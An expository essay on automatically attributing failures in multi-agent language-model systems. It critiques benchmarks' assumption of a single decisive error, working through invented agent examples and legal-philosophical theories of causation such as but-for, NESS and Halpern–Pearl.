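# The single-decisive-error assumption in automated failure attribution for multi-agent AI systems

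## What automated failure attribution is asked to do

Automated failure attribution is the attempt to identify, with a program, which part of a multi-agent AI system caused a task to fail. In this literature, an agent is a language model with memory, a planning routine and tools such as a web browser. It works in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work on one task and send each other messages. For example, one might draw up a plan while another searches the web and a third checks the result.

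A run is the ordered record of everything a multi-agent system does, from the start of a task to its outcome. Papers also call it a "trajectory", "trace" or "log". A run consists of numbered steps, each one action or message by one agent. Most work assumes that agents take turns, one per step, so a step number also identifies an agent. The run as a whole either succeeds or fails.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a typical failure in a task that asked for the number of films common to two rankings. At step 12, an agent named WebSurfer fetched a table of film rankings. At step 16, a second agent, Assistant, compared the two lists and counted Wonder Woman 1984 in the domestic top ten, although the table placed it just below Demon Slayer, which was tenth. The answer given at step 19 was five films, but the correct answer was six. The expected attribution is "Assistant,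 step 16".

Developers want to automate failure attribution because it is still a manual step in improving their systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle: test the system on a benchmark, read the failed runs to find the faulty component, change it, and test again. The testing is automated, but reading the failed runs takes someone who understands both the task and the system. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, adds that close collaboration between agents makes this reading harder. An invented fact or a wrong tool call can pass through several rounds of messages, so the origin of a wrong answer may be far back in the run.

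### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues proposed automated failure attribution as a research problem in 2025 and published a dataset for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world questions for AI assistants.

The dataset is less varied than the figure of 127 suggests. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm named CaptainAgent assembled a team of GPT-4o agents to suit the question, so each team contributes a single failure. The other 58 runs all come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. The algorithm-generated runs have at most ten steps, while the hand-crafted ones have up to 130. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports averages of 8.7 and 51.6. Zhang and colleagues tested Magentic-One on only 30 of the GAIA questions because its long logs were laborious to label.

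Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs in about 84 hours of combined work, or a little under half an hour per run. Their instructions were to identify the one agent primarily responsible and the step at which the error occurred, and to give a reason in plain words. They were often unsure and settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the question and the complete log, then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to contain a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, discards the other half, and repeats until one step remains. They ran each method with and without the reference answer to the original question, because developers have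 that answer for a test set but not for a live system.

Averaged over the two subsets, with and without the reference answer, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent, from the all-at-once method, and 14.2% for the step, from the step-by-step method. Random guessing finds the agent 29.1% of the time on the algorithm-generated runs and 12.0% on the hand-crafted ones, so the agent score is well above chance. For the step, guessing gives 19.1% and 4.2% respectively. Without the reference answer, all three methods fell below 19.1% on the algorithm-generated runs, so they did worse than chance at finding the labelled step in logs of ten steps or fewer. Reasoning models helped little. On the hand-crafted steps, OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% at best and DeepSeek R1 6.9%.

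The judges were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, the agent that each of the three methods named most often was also the one the experts blamed most often. That could be enough for a developer who only wants to know which agent needs attention.

### Scores in late 2026

Later methods have raised the step score considerably, mostly by giving the judge some structure to work with. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA maps which steps used information from which others and traces the wrong answer backwards. It also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, then shortlists up to four candidates. A model judges which repair would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks handoffs by testing whether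 the agent used its source faithfully in each decision. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of dependencies between steps and estimates how far correcting each candidate would move the outcome towards the right answer. CoLFA selects the steps that fed into the final result and passes them to a model in a single call. DeFA, the method behind the film example, traces how each suspicious event spread through the rest of the run.

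The table gives exact step accuracy on Who&When in per cent. Where a paper reports scores only for the two subsets, the last column is the average of those scores, weighted by the number of runs.

| Method | Judging model | Reference answer supplied | 126 algorithm-generated runs | 58 hand-crafted runs | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Zhang and colleagues) | none | no | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
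| Step-by-step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | yes | 25.5 | 7.0 | 19.7 |
| Step-by-step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | no | 15.3 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | no | 50.0 | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| BLADE (Guo and colleagues) | Jev | no | 54.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| DCFA (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1-671B | yes | 53.2 | 22.4 | 43.5 |
| CoLFA (Luo and colleagues) | GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 54.8 | 29.3 | 46.7 |
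| CoLFA (Luo and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 52.4 | 32.8 | 46.2 |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | no | – | – | 52.7 |

DeFA has the highest pooled score, 97 of 184 runs, and names the right agent in 72.3% of the 184. On the hand-crafted runs alone, EMFA has the best agent score among these methods, 74.1%. The best step score on the full hand-crafted subset comes from RAFFLES, an older method that is not in the table. Luo and colleagues reran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the reference answer, and it found 36.2% of the labelled steps.

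I would not rank the methods on these numbers, since the set-ups differ too much.

When Luo and colleagues reran DCFA in a common set-up, it scored 37.5% and 36.4% over all 184 runs with two newer models, well under the 43.5% implied by the best figures in the DCFA paper. Much of the progress also comes from the judging model. Jev, the model behind BLADE, returns probabilities over fixed options instead of text. When Guo and colleagues asked it the plain all-at-once question, it found 50.0% and 24.1% of the steps on the two subsets. Auditing the handoffs found the step in nine more of the 184 runs. Newer models do not always do well, however. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same plain question, it located two of the 58 errors in the hand-crafted subset.

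*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher figures from direct prompting, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 39.3% step accuracy on hand-crafted runs. The percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests that they come from about half of the dataset. The hand-crafted runs used are also easier because they are shorter, averaging 29 steps compared with 51.6 in the full subset.

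*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the labelled step's position in the run as the main confound in step attribution. If labels cluster near certain positions, a rule that always picks one of them scores well without using the run's content, so the paper reports scores as gains over such a baseline. None of the figures in the table includes this correction.

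Even if its reported score is taken at face value, the best method misses the labelled step in nearly half of the runs. LongRCA is a newer collection of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. On this collection, CoLFA's best exact score is 23.6%, and the judge does not receive the reference answer.

### One agent and one step

In all of this work, the answer is a single decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Zhang et al. acknowledged that a run may contain several such errors and chose to report the earliest. Liao et al. and Guo et al. repeat that choice in their problem statements. The three original judging methods are also built to give a single answer. For example, step-by-step stops at the first mistake and binary search discards half of the log at every turn, so neither can return two steps. In BLADE, CoLFA and DeFA, the judge picks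 a step, which determines the agent, so the whole answer is one number.

Wang and colleagues return a single step even when several errors contribute to a failure. If no single correction would fully restore the right outcome, they define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Their example is a puzzle about the programming language Unlambda. WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the Orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and Assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. Wang and colleagues say the first two errors contributed to the failure, but they return only step 12.

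The format also shapes the training data. Zheng and colleagues train simple classifiers on a model's internal activations. They treat the labelled step in each run as the only positive example and every other step as a negative, even if it contains a mistake. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranker to place the labelled record above the others in the same run. Its scoring can accept more than one label where a benchmark allows it, but the method outputs one actor, one step and one type of error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) keeps only runs that contain a single error.

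Who&When Pro, the much larger successor to Who&When, has a single label for each failure by construction. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, injected one controlled error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. This gives the label a far firmer causal basis than an expert's reading of a log, but it excludes failures that require two errors. Scores on the benchmark are also much higher. RecordRoute finds the exact step in 90.9% of its text runs, compared with 27.1% on TraceElephant, a set of 218 naturally occurring failures. The benchmarks also differ in run length and other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to injection alone.

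### A five-agent example

An invented example illustrates what the format can and cannot represent. Five agents have to report one figure. Planner A assigns the work (step 1), solver B returns a number (step 2), and solver C returns another (step 3). Aggregator D combines the two numbers into one result (step 4), and checker E reviews that result before it leaves the system (step 5). B and C both make a mistake. The outcome depends on how D combines their numbers.

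Under the "match" rule, A gives B and C the same question, and D accepts a figure only if the two agree. Otherwise D asks again and, in this example, gets the right figure on the second request. Suppose the right figure is 100 and B and C both return 120. D accepts 120 because they agree, E approves it, and the run fails.

Under the "sum" rule, A splits the quantity in two and D adds the parts. The correct parts are 40 and 60, but B returns 50 and C returns 75, so D reports 125 instead of 100. E approves this answer too.

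Anyone labeling either run in the Who&When format must record B at step 2 or C at step 3 and omit the other solver's mistake.

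## What counts as the decisive error

Whether B or C goes into the label depends on the definition of a decisive error, and researchers use several. Most papers on failure attribution start from the one Zhang and colleagues wrote for Who&When.

### The Who&When formula

The formula represents a run as a sequence τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T), where each s is a state of the system, each a is the action one agent takes in that state, and T marks the end of the run. Transitions between states are probabilistic, so the same action can have different consequences.

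The outcome Z(τ) of a run τ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A pair (i, t) stands for a mistake that agent i made at step t. A run can contain many mistakes, and not all of them lead to failure.

To test a mistake, replace the wrong action a_t with a correct one and leave every step before t as it was. The actions after t are, in the paper's wording, "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Zhang and colleagues call this change the intervention, and it produces a new run, τ′. The indicator Δ(i, t) is 1 if the original run failed and the new one succeeds, that is, if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. Otherwise it is 0. A mistake with an indicator of 1 is a decisive error. Two more lines complete the definition:

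- C(τ) = the set of all pairs (i, t) with Δ(i, t) = 1
- label(τ) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

C(τ), which is unrelated to solver C in the five-agent example, can contain any number of errors, and only the last line reduces them to one. Zhang and colleagues call the earliest decisive error the principal cause of the failure, but they give no argument that it contributed more than the others.

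The "match" run shows that the choice of decisive error can depend only on which agent answered first. If B's 120 is corrected to 100, D sees two different figures, asks again and gets the right one. Correcting C's answer has the same effect. Both errors therefore belong to C(τ), and the rule keeps B's because B answered first. If the planner had called on C before B, the rule would have kept C's error instead.

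Labelling the earliest error is an older practice. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions, labels only the first wrong step, on the grounds that later steps are hard to call right or wrong. If a solution arrives at x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce wrong numbers. This is a good reason when each step builds on the one before. It does not apply to B and C, which worked separately, so C's 75 in the "sum" run is wrong whatever B returned.

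### If every later step goes right

Which step counts as decisive depends on what the clause about later actions means. Suppose it means that every action after t becomes correct. Correcting the first mistake in a failed run then produces a run with no mistakes, because every earlier step was already correct. Unless the task was impossible to begin with, the new run succeeds, so the first mistake has an indicator of 1. The earliest rule then always selects it, since no mistake comes before it.

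On this reading, "decisive error" means the first mistake, however trivial. A judge could find it by checking the steps in order, without asking why the run failed.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts this reading almost word for word, letting the rest of the run "unfold correctly" after the correction. Three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run, including one critical error in each run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 104 persisted to the end, and 22 stayed in the run without affecting anything, as when an agent counts four search results as two and no later decision uses the count. Under this reading, if a miscount like that is the first mistake in a run, the formula makes it the decisive error.

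Qi, Yin and colleagues write that the critical error need not be the first local error, which conflicts with a literal reading of their own definition. Their method first discards errors that the agents repaired with little effort or that did not affect the outcome. A language model then chooses among the remaining errors, because they consider picking the earliest one insufficient.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), annotators use a more modest label, "first mistake," for the earliest incorrect step in a run. The label implies nothing about what would have happened without that mistake, and a run that contains one can still succeed if a later step offsets it.

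### If the same agents run on

On the other reading, only the action at step t changes, and the same agents continue with whatever faults they have. *ReCast* uses this reading, keeping the history before t fixed while the system re-executes the run from the corrected action.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, turned the idea into a procedure for labelling data. An "analyzer" model sees the whole failed run, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. It goes through the steps in order and proposes a small correction at each, one that mends the local error without giving away the solution. The system then runs on from that step. The first correction that leads to success supplies the label. (Their formula for the set of decisive errors has success and failure the wrong way round, but the algorithm is consistent.)

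In the "sum" run, the right parts are 40 and 60. Correcting B's 50 to 40 leaves C's 75 in place, so D reports 115. Correcting C's 75 to 60 instead leaves B's 50 in place, so D reports 110. Both runs fail. If checker E may send a figure back for one more attempt, and B and C give the same answers when D asks them again, then correcting E's approval of the wrong total does not make the run succeed either. No single correction has an indicator of 1, so C(τ) is empty and the rule has no error to return.

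*ReCast* describes the earliest decisive error as "unique by definition". It is unique if it exists, but the definition does not guarantee that it exists.

Under a milder version of this reading, later agents respond sensibly to the corrected step, so errors caused by the original mistake disappear but independent errors remain. This is probably the most natural sense of "adjusted accordingly", and it would handle the algebra example, since correcting x also corrects the numbers derived from it. It does not help with the "sum" run, because B's error did not cause C's.

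The replacement also has to be correct in itself. If it only had to lead to success, B could return 25, and C's 75 would bring the total to 100. AgenTracer rules this out with its instruction to fix only the local error.

AgenTracer's algorithm adds a failed run to the dataset only when a single correction makes the run succeed. Every labelled run has a decisive error because of this filter, so a model trained on the dataset gets no examples of failures that need two corrections.

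*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, uses replay to test a suspect step. The method changes the step's input and follows the system for the next three steps instead of running the task to its end. The paper reports that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not lead to success over a long run. It describes the method as a test of "local responsibility", not proof that the step was sufficient to decide the outcome.

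When a replay succeeds, the reason may still be unclear, because restarting a run at step t resamples every later action, and the improvement may come from those. In the "sum" run, a restart from planner A's correct first step could succeed because B and C did better the second time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) calls this the run-forward confound. It has a special rule for it and compares distributions of outcomes instead of single reruns.

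### What annotators and judges had to look for

The experts who labelled Who&When did not rerun anything. They read the logs, and the guideline they followed differs from the formula.

The annotators first chose the agent they held directly responsible, and the guideline allowed for "some subjectivity". If several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the one with the most serious mistake. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent. They then had to choose one of that agent's steps.

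Annotators do not consider time order when they choose the agent. In the "match" run, the formula selects B because B acted first, whereas an annotator has to decide which of two identical errors is more serious. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subtle and sometimes subjective. I think it matters more that annotators must name an agent even when none clearly erred. Every failed run therefore has a label, including any run with an empty C(τ), so the dataset cannot be used to measure how often the single-error assumption fails.

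The judging models worked from yet other descriptions:

- The all-at-once prompt requests the agent directly responsible for the wrong solution, and then the step at which that agent first made a mistake.
- The binary-search prompt directs the model to the "most critical mistake".
- The step-by-step prompt requires a yes or no on whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution.

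In a run with several mistakes, a judge can follow its prompt exactly and still choose a different step from the labelled one. This mismatch between prompt and label may account for some of the low step scores, but the published figures do not separate it from errors in the judge's reasoning.

When several repairs each seem able to save the run, Liao and colleagues' EMFA chooses among them using preset principles. These separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only acted on it, passed it along or exposed it. This is sensible when a single error carries through the run, but it gives no basis for choosing between B and C, because each introduced an error of its own.

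### The point of no return

Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, along with the agent that acted at that step. Failure is inevitable at step t if every feasible continuation of the run after t fails. They identify the step first and then the agent, the reverse of the order in the Who&When guideline.

They also take roles into account. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch such inventions. The run can still recover until the verifier misses the invention, so the label goes to the verifier. In the "sum" run, the label goes to E at step 5, because E could have sent the total back and the solvers could have done better on a second attempt, even if in practice they would not have.

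This label depends on what E can do. If E could only approve or reject, the label would move back three steps to B, because after B's answer of 50, no correct answer from C could make the total 100.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) similarly defines the decisive error as the action that puts the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. *CORRECT* (2025) describes it in words as an error that makes success impossible once an agent has committed it, but defines it formally as an error whose replacement turns failure into success. An error can have one of these properties without the other. E's approval in the "sum" run has only the first, because the run is over once E approves and sending the total back would not have helped. B's error in the "match" run has only the second, because C could still have returned 100 and exposed the disagreement.

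*AgentRx* (2026) has a rule that sounds similar to TraceElephant's but can give a different answer. Annotators mark every failure in a run, then pick as critical the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. They judge by what happened in the run, whereas Chen and colleagues consider what could still have happened. The "sum" run never recovered from B's error, so that error is the critical one. AgentRx also keeps the full list of failures, so C's error and E's approval would stay on record.

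An advantage of the inevitability rule is that it always identifies a decisive step. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) proves this for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. A position is recoverable if some sequence of actions within the remaining step budget would complete the task. A solvable task starts from a recoverable position, and a failed run ends in an unrecoverable one. A run cannot go from unrecoverable back to recoverable, because any route to success from the later position would also have been available from the earlier one. Exactly one step therefore takes the run from recoverable to unrecoverable. The proof assumes a fixed budget and a browser that always responds to an action in the same way.

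This definition can pick out an arbitrary step, though. If an agent clicks through the wrong pages until its step budget runs out, it loses its last chance to succeed when a click leaves too few steps to finish. The same paper mentions another reading, in which the failure point is the step where the agent enters a loop it never escapes, which may be much earlier.

A further problem with TraceElephant's formal version is that it allows for lucky recoveries. After B's 50, C might return 50 by mistake, which would make the total right, or D might add the parts wrongly and arrive at 100. A language model gives almost any output some small probability, so if every possible continuation counts as feasible, failure is hardly ever inevitable until the final message has been sent. The label would then nearly always fall on the last step, just as the first reading of the Who&When formula always puts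 it on the first mistake. Chen and colleagues' annotators evidently did not work this way, because most of the labelled steps in Magentic-One and in SWE-Agent, a single-agent system for repairing software, come early in the run. The annotators must have counted only continuations they could reasonably expect from the agents, which is a matter of judgement.

### The correction that helps most

When no single correction saves a run, Wang and colleagues choose the one that reduces the failure most. This requires a measure of how badly a run failed, which Z cannot provide. In the "sum" run, Z stays at 1 whether one corrects B or C.

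DCFA measures the failure by comparing a predicted outcome with the right answer. A model first writes a fully corrected version of the run. For each step i, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after i, and a model predicts the outcome of this hybrid. An encoder turns the prediction and the right answer into vectors, and their cosine similarity is the score S(i). The credit for step i is S(i) − S(i−1), the improvement from correcting step i once all the earlier steps are correct.

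For the "sum" run, numerical distance can replace the text score. The original total is 25 too high. Correcting B alone leaves it 15 too high, and correcting C alone leaves it 10 too high, so C has the decisive error. C also has the higher cumulative score, with 15 for the second correction compared with B's 10 for the first. A text encoder might not place "110" closer than "115" to "100".

However, the cumulative score does not always agree with the definition. In the "match" run, correcting B already restores the right answer, so B gets all the credit, even though correcting C alone would also have restored it.

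### One run, six labels

The table applies the rules to the "sum" run. As before, E may send a total back once, and B and C would repeat their answers.

| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When formula, every later step correct | B, step 2 | B made the first mistake |
| Who&When formula, same agents run on | none | Every single correction still ends in a wrong total |
| Who&When annotation guideline | C, step 3 | C's error is the larger, 15 against 10 |
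| AgentRx | B, step 2 | The run never recovered from B's error |
| TraceElephant | E, step 5 | E let the last chance of recovery pass |
| DCFA | C, step 3 | Correcting C brings the total closest to 100 |

The rules give the label to three different agents, and one rule gives it to none. The guideline entry is the least certain. B's and C's figures are both 25% too high, so an annotator who compares errors by proportion would find a tie, and another might consider E's approval the most serious mistake.

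The label in each row follows its rule, so the disagreements come from the rules rather than from careless labelling. A judge that applied TraceElephant's rule perfectly would score zero on this run if it were graded against a label made with any of the other rules.

### The case for one label

There are still good reasons to ask for a single step. Developers need a place to start, and a list of seven or eight local errors gives them little guidance if most of those errors did no harm. Even an incomplete diagnosis can help. When Qi, Yin and colleagues turned the diagnosis of a failed run into advice and repeated the task, success improved by 10.8% on average. Advice drawn from a few past failures improved success on other tasks by 5.7%, which is better evidence because a second attempt at the same task can succeed without any advice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that existing multi-agent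 systems improved by 4.8% to 14.2% when given AgenTracer's diagnoses.

Finding one error also takes less compute than finding all of them. The step-by-step judge rereads the log up to the current step each time it moves on, so the amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps it checks. If the first mistake is at step 10 of a 50-step log, a judge that stops there reads the equivalent of 55 steps, while one that had to list every mistake would read 1,275.

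Scoring takes even less work, since it only compares two numbers, and it can allow for near misses. On the hand-crafted runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the all-at-once method came within one step of the label 12.1% of the time and within five steps 43.1% of the time. However, the distance between two steps in the log is a poor guide to whether they are causally related. If the label for the "sum" run is C at step 3, a judge that names D at step 4 is only one step away, although D did nothing wrong.

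Scores that are easy to compute are useful only if a judge cannot score well without analyzing the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that surface cues can sometimes predict the label. A judge trained on such labels learns the cues and picks the wrong step in runs where they do not predict the label.

The strongest argument is that mistakes in diagnosing single runs may matter less when the diagnoses are totaled over many runs. The three original methods identified the same most-blamed agent in Magentic-One as the experts did, and two also identified the same top two agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such totals are a more practical basis for improving a system than single diagnoses. The evidence is thin because it comes from 58 failed runs of one system.

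Totaling the labels over many runs evens out random errors, but it does not remove the effect of the rule used to assign them. If a system always calls B before C and all its failures resemble the "match" run, the earliest-error rule assigns every failure to B. Over a thousand runs, C is never blamed, even though it was wrong in every one.

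## Joint, redundant and pre-empted causes

When two agents both make errors in a failed run, how each error contributes to the failure depends on how the rest of the system combines them. Writers on causation distinguish three cases. In joint causation, the failure requires several errors together, so correcting any one of them prevents it. In overdetermination, each of several errors is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one does not prevent it. In pre-emption, one error causes the failure before another can, but the other would have caused it if the first had not occurred.

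The "match" run is a case of joint causation, because D accepts the wrong figure only when B and C agree on it. The "sum" run is a case of overdetermination, because B's 50 and C's 75 each make the total wrong whatever the other agent does.

Pre-emption needs a different rule. Under the "highest" rule, A gives B and C the same question and D reports the higher of their two figures, as it might for a cost estimate that must not come out too low. The right figure is again 100. B returns 130 and C returns 120, so D reports 130 and C's mistake has no effect on the report. If B had returned 100, however, D would have reported C's 120.

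The table shows what D reports after a developer corrects one or both solvers and leaves the other agents unchanged. The entries hold if E can only approve or reject a figure and so cannot supply the correct one.

| Correction | "match" | "sum" | "highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, wrong | 125, wrong | 130, wrong |
| B only | 100, right | 115, wrong | 120, wrong |
| C only | 100, right | 110, wrong | 130, wrong |
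| B and C | 100, right | 100, right | 100, right |

The set of decisive errors, C(τ), is therefore empty for the "highest" run as well as the "sum" run. The earliest-error rule again identifies no error, although B's mistake plainly led to the wrong answer.

### The but-for test

The Who&When indicator Δ is a version of the but-for test from law. Something is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Robertson (2009) describes how lawyers apply the test. They imagine the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, change nothing else, and ask whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the other agents keep their faults when one agent's error is corrected, but under the legal test they would.

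The but-for test has a well-known gap, which Halpern (2015) illustrates in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test, even though we want to call it the cause.

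Courts have faced the same problem. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two large fires merged and burned down the plaintiff's house. Wright (2001) points out in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the but-for test absurdly implies in such cases that neither fire contributed, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway.

According to Wright, an event that passes the but-for test is a cause, but an event that fails it may still be one. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition he compares. So if the replays are sound, every error in C(τ) is a cause of the failure, but errors outside C(τ) may be causes too. In the "sum" run, C(τ) is empty, so no single correction prevents the failure, but B and C may still have caused it.

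### The NESS test

Wright's alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". He set it out in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), refining an idea that the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had proposed in 1959. In his 2001 version, a condition contributed to an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it.

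The test starts with a set of conditions that actually occurred and together guarantee the failure. A condition in the set contributed to the failure if the others would not guarantee it on their own. One such set is enough, even if other sets would have produced the same failure.

In the "sum" run, A's division of the task, B's 50 and D's addition guarantee a wrong total whether C returns 60 or 75. Without B's 50, the other two do not guarantee it, so B's error contributed. The same reasoning with a set that includes C's 75 but not B's 50 shows that C's error contributed too. In the "match" run, every sufficient set needs both errors, so the NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test.

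In the "highest" run, the requirement that the set be actually sufficient rules out C's error as a cause but not B's. Wright considers a variant of the two fires in which one burns the house down before the other arrives. A fire destroys a house only by reaching it while it still stands, which the late fire never did. Likewise, a wrong figure spoils the report only if D passes it on, and D passed on B's 130 and discarded C's 120.

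The word "necessary" excludes irrelevant details. In Wright's example, the person who started a fire wore a pink ribbon. One can add the ribbon to any set of conditions that guarantees the fire, but the set guarantees the fire without it.

The NESS test also covers errors that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, twenty-six mill owners had each let a "merely nominal" amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the land downstream useless. No single discharge would have caused this, and removing any one would apparently not have prevented it. But some number of discharges, N, was enough, and each owner's discharge was a necessary part of a set of N. A multi-agent system can fail in the same way. Suppose D asks five solvers the same question, takes the majority answer, and all five return the same wrong figure. Three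 wrong answers are enough, so each error is a necessary part of a sufficient set of three, even though correcting one or two solvers would not save the run.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work in the area. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept his test and that courts increasingly do. The praise from Fumerton and Kress is better evidence of the test's reception, because Wright is describing his own work and their objections led him to reword it.

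The NESS test identifies contributing conditions, whether or not they are mistakes. In the "sum" run, A's division of the task and D's addition also pass the test, even though A and D did nothing wrong. Attribution therefore needs a separate judgement about which actions were mistakes.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more formal definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. All three versions describe a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. To test a change, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates the variables that depend on that variable.

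For the five-agent example, let b = 1 if B's figure is wrong, c = 1 if C's figure is wrong, and f = 1 if the run fails. The equations are:

- "match": f = 1 if b = 1 and c = 1
- "sum": f = 1 if b = 1 or c = 1
- "highest": p = b; q = 1 if c = 1 and p = 0; f = 1 if p = 1 or q = 1

In the "highest" equations, p = 1 means that D reports B's wrong figure and q = 1 means that D reports C's.

Under the modified definition, an event or a group of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

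- **AC1:** X and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2:** Changing X, while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had, makes the outcome disappear.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

With no variables held fixed and a single event for X, AC2 is the but-for test.

In the "match" run, setting either b or c alone to 0 gives f = 0, so B's error and C's error are two separate causes. In the "sum" run, setting b to 0 while c keeps its actual value of 1 still produces a failure. Setting both to 0 prevents it, so the cause is the pair, and each error is only part of a cause. Under Halpern's 2001 and 2005 versions, each error is a cause in both runs, because those versions also allow setting the other variable to a value it did not have. Halpern sees an advantage in the modified definition because it separates joint causation from overdetermination.

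In the "highest" run, q is 0 because D did not report C's figure. If we hold q at 0 and set b to 0, no wrong figure reaches the report and f = 0, so B's error is a cause. Setting c to 0 changes nothing, because B's 130 still reaches the report, so C's error is not a cause. AC3 rules out the pair of errors as a cause because B's error meets AC2 by itself.

This result depends on p and q. Without them, the equation for "highest" would be the same as for "sum", and one could not tell a discarded figure from one that D used. Halpern makes the same point about the rocks, where the model needs a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. A judge of a failed run therefore needs a log that shows which message D acted on, as well as which messages it received.

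The verdicts also depend on which alternatives the model includes. In the equations, each solver either gives the right answer or makes the mistake it actually made. If the model also let B return the lucky 25, B's 50 would pass the but-for test in the "sum" run. Halpern's definition accepts any alternative value that the model contains, so whoever builds the model has to leave out lucky mistakes.

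The other choice is how to describe the outcome. If the outcome in the "sum" run is "D reports 125" instead of "D reports a wrong figure", both errors become but-for causes, since correcting either solver changes the total. In a similar example from Halpern, lightning and a dropped match each suffice to start a forest fire. Each is only part of a cause in the simple model but becomes a cause when the model also records how the fire came about. The "sum" run has no decisive error partly because Z records only success or failure. But Wright warns that a very fine-grained description of the result can presuppose the answer to the causal question.

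### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or no for each error. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 if an event is not a cause of the outcome and otherwise 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote has degree 1 because the result already depends on it. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has degree 1/6.

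In the "match" run, correcting B's error alone would prevent the failure, so k = 0 and B's degree is 1. The same holds for C. In the "sum" run, the outcome depends on B only after C is corrected, so k = 1 and B's degree is 1/2, as is C's. With five solvers that all return the same wrong figure, k = 2 and each has degree 1/3.

In the "highest" run, C's degree is 0 because its error is not a cause, but B's degree is less clear. It is 1 if we may hold q at 0, since that leaves every variable except b at its actual value. But then B returns 100, C returns 120, and D discards the higher figure, against its own rule. Chockler and Halpern raise this worry about the bottle example, where the same step requires Billy's accurate throw to miss. If we exclude such scenarios, we have to correct C first, and B's degree falls to 1/2.

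| Test | "match" | "sum" | "highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | B and C | Neither | Neither |
| NESS | B and C | B and C | B |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | B and C, separately | B and C, as a pair | B |
| Degree of responsibility | B 1, C 1 | B 1/2, C 1/2 | B 1 or 1/2, C 0 |

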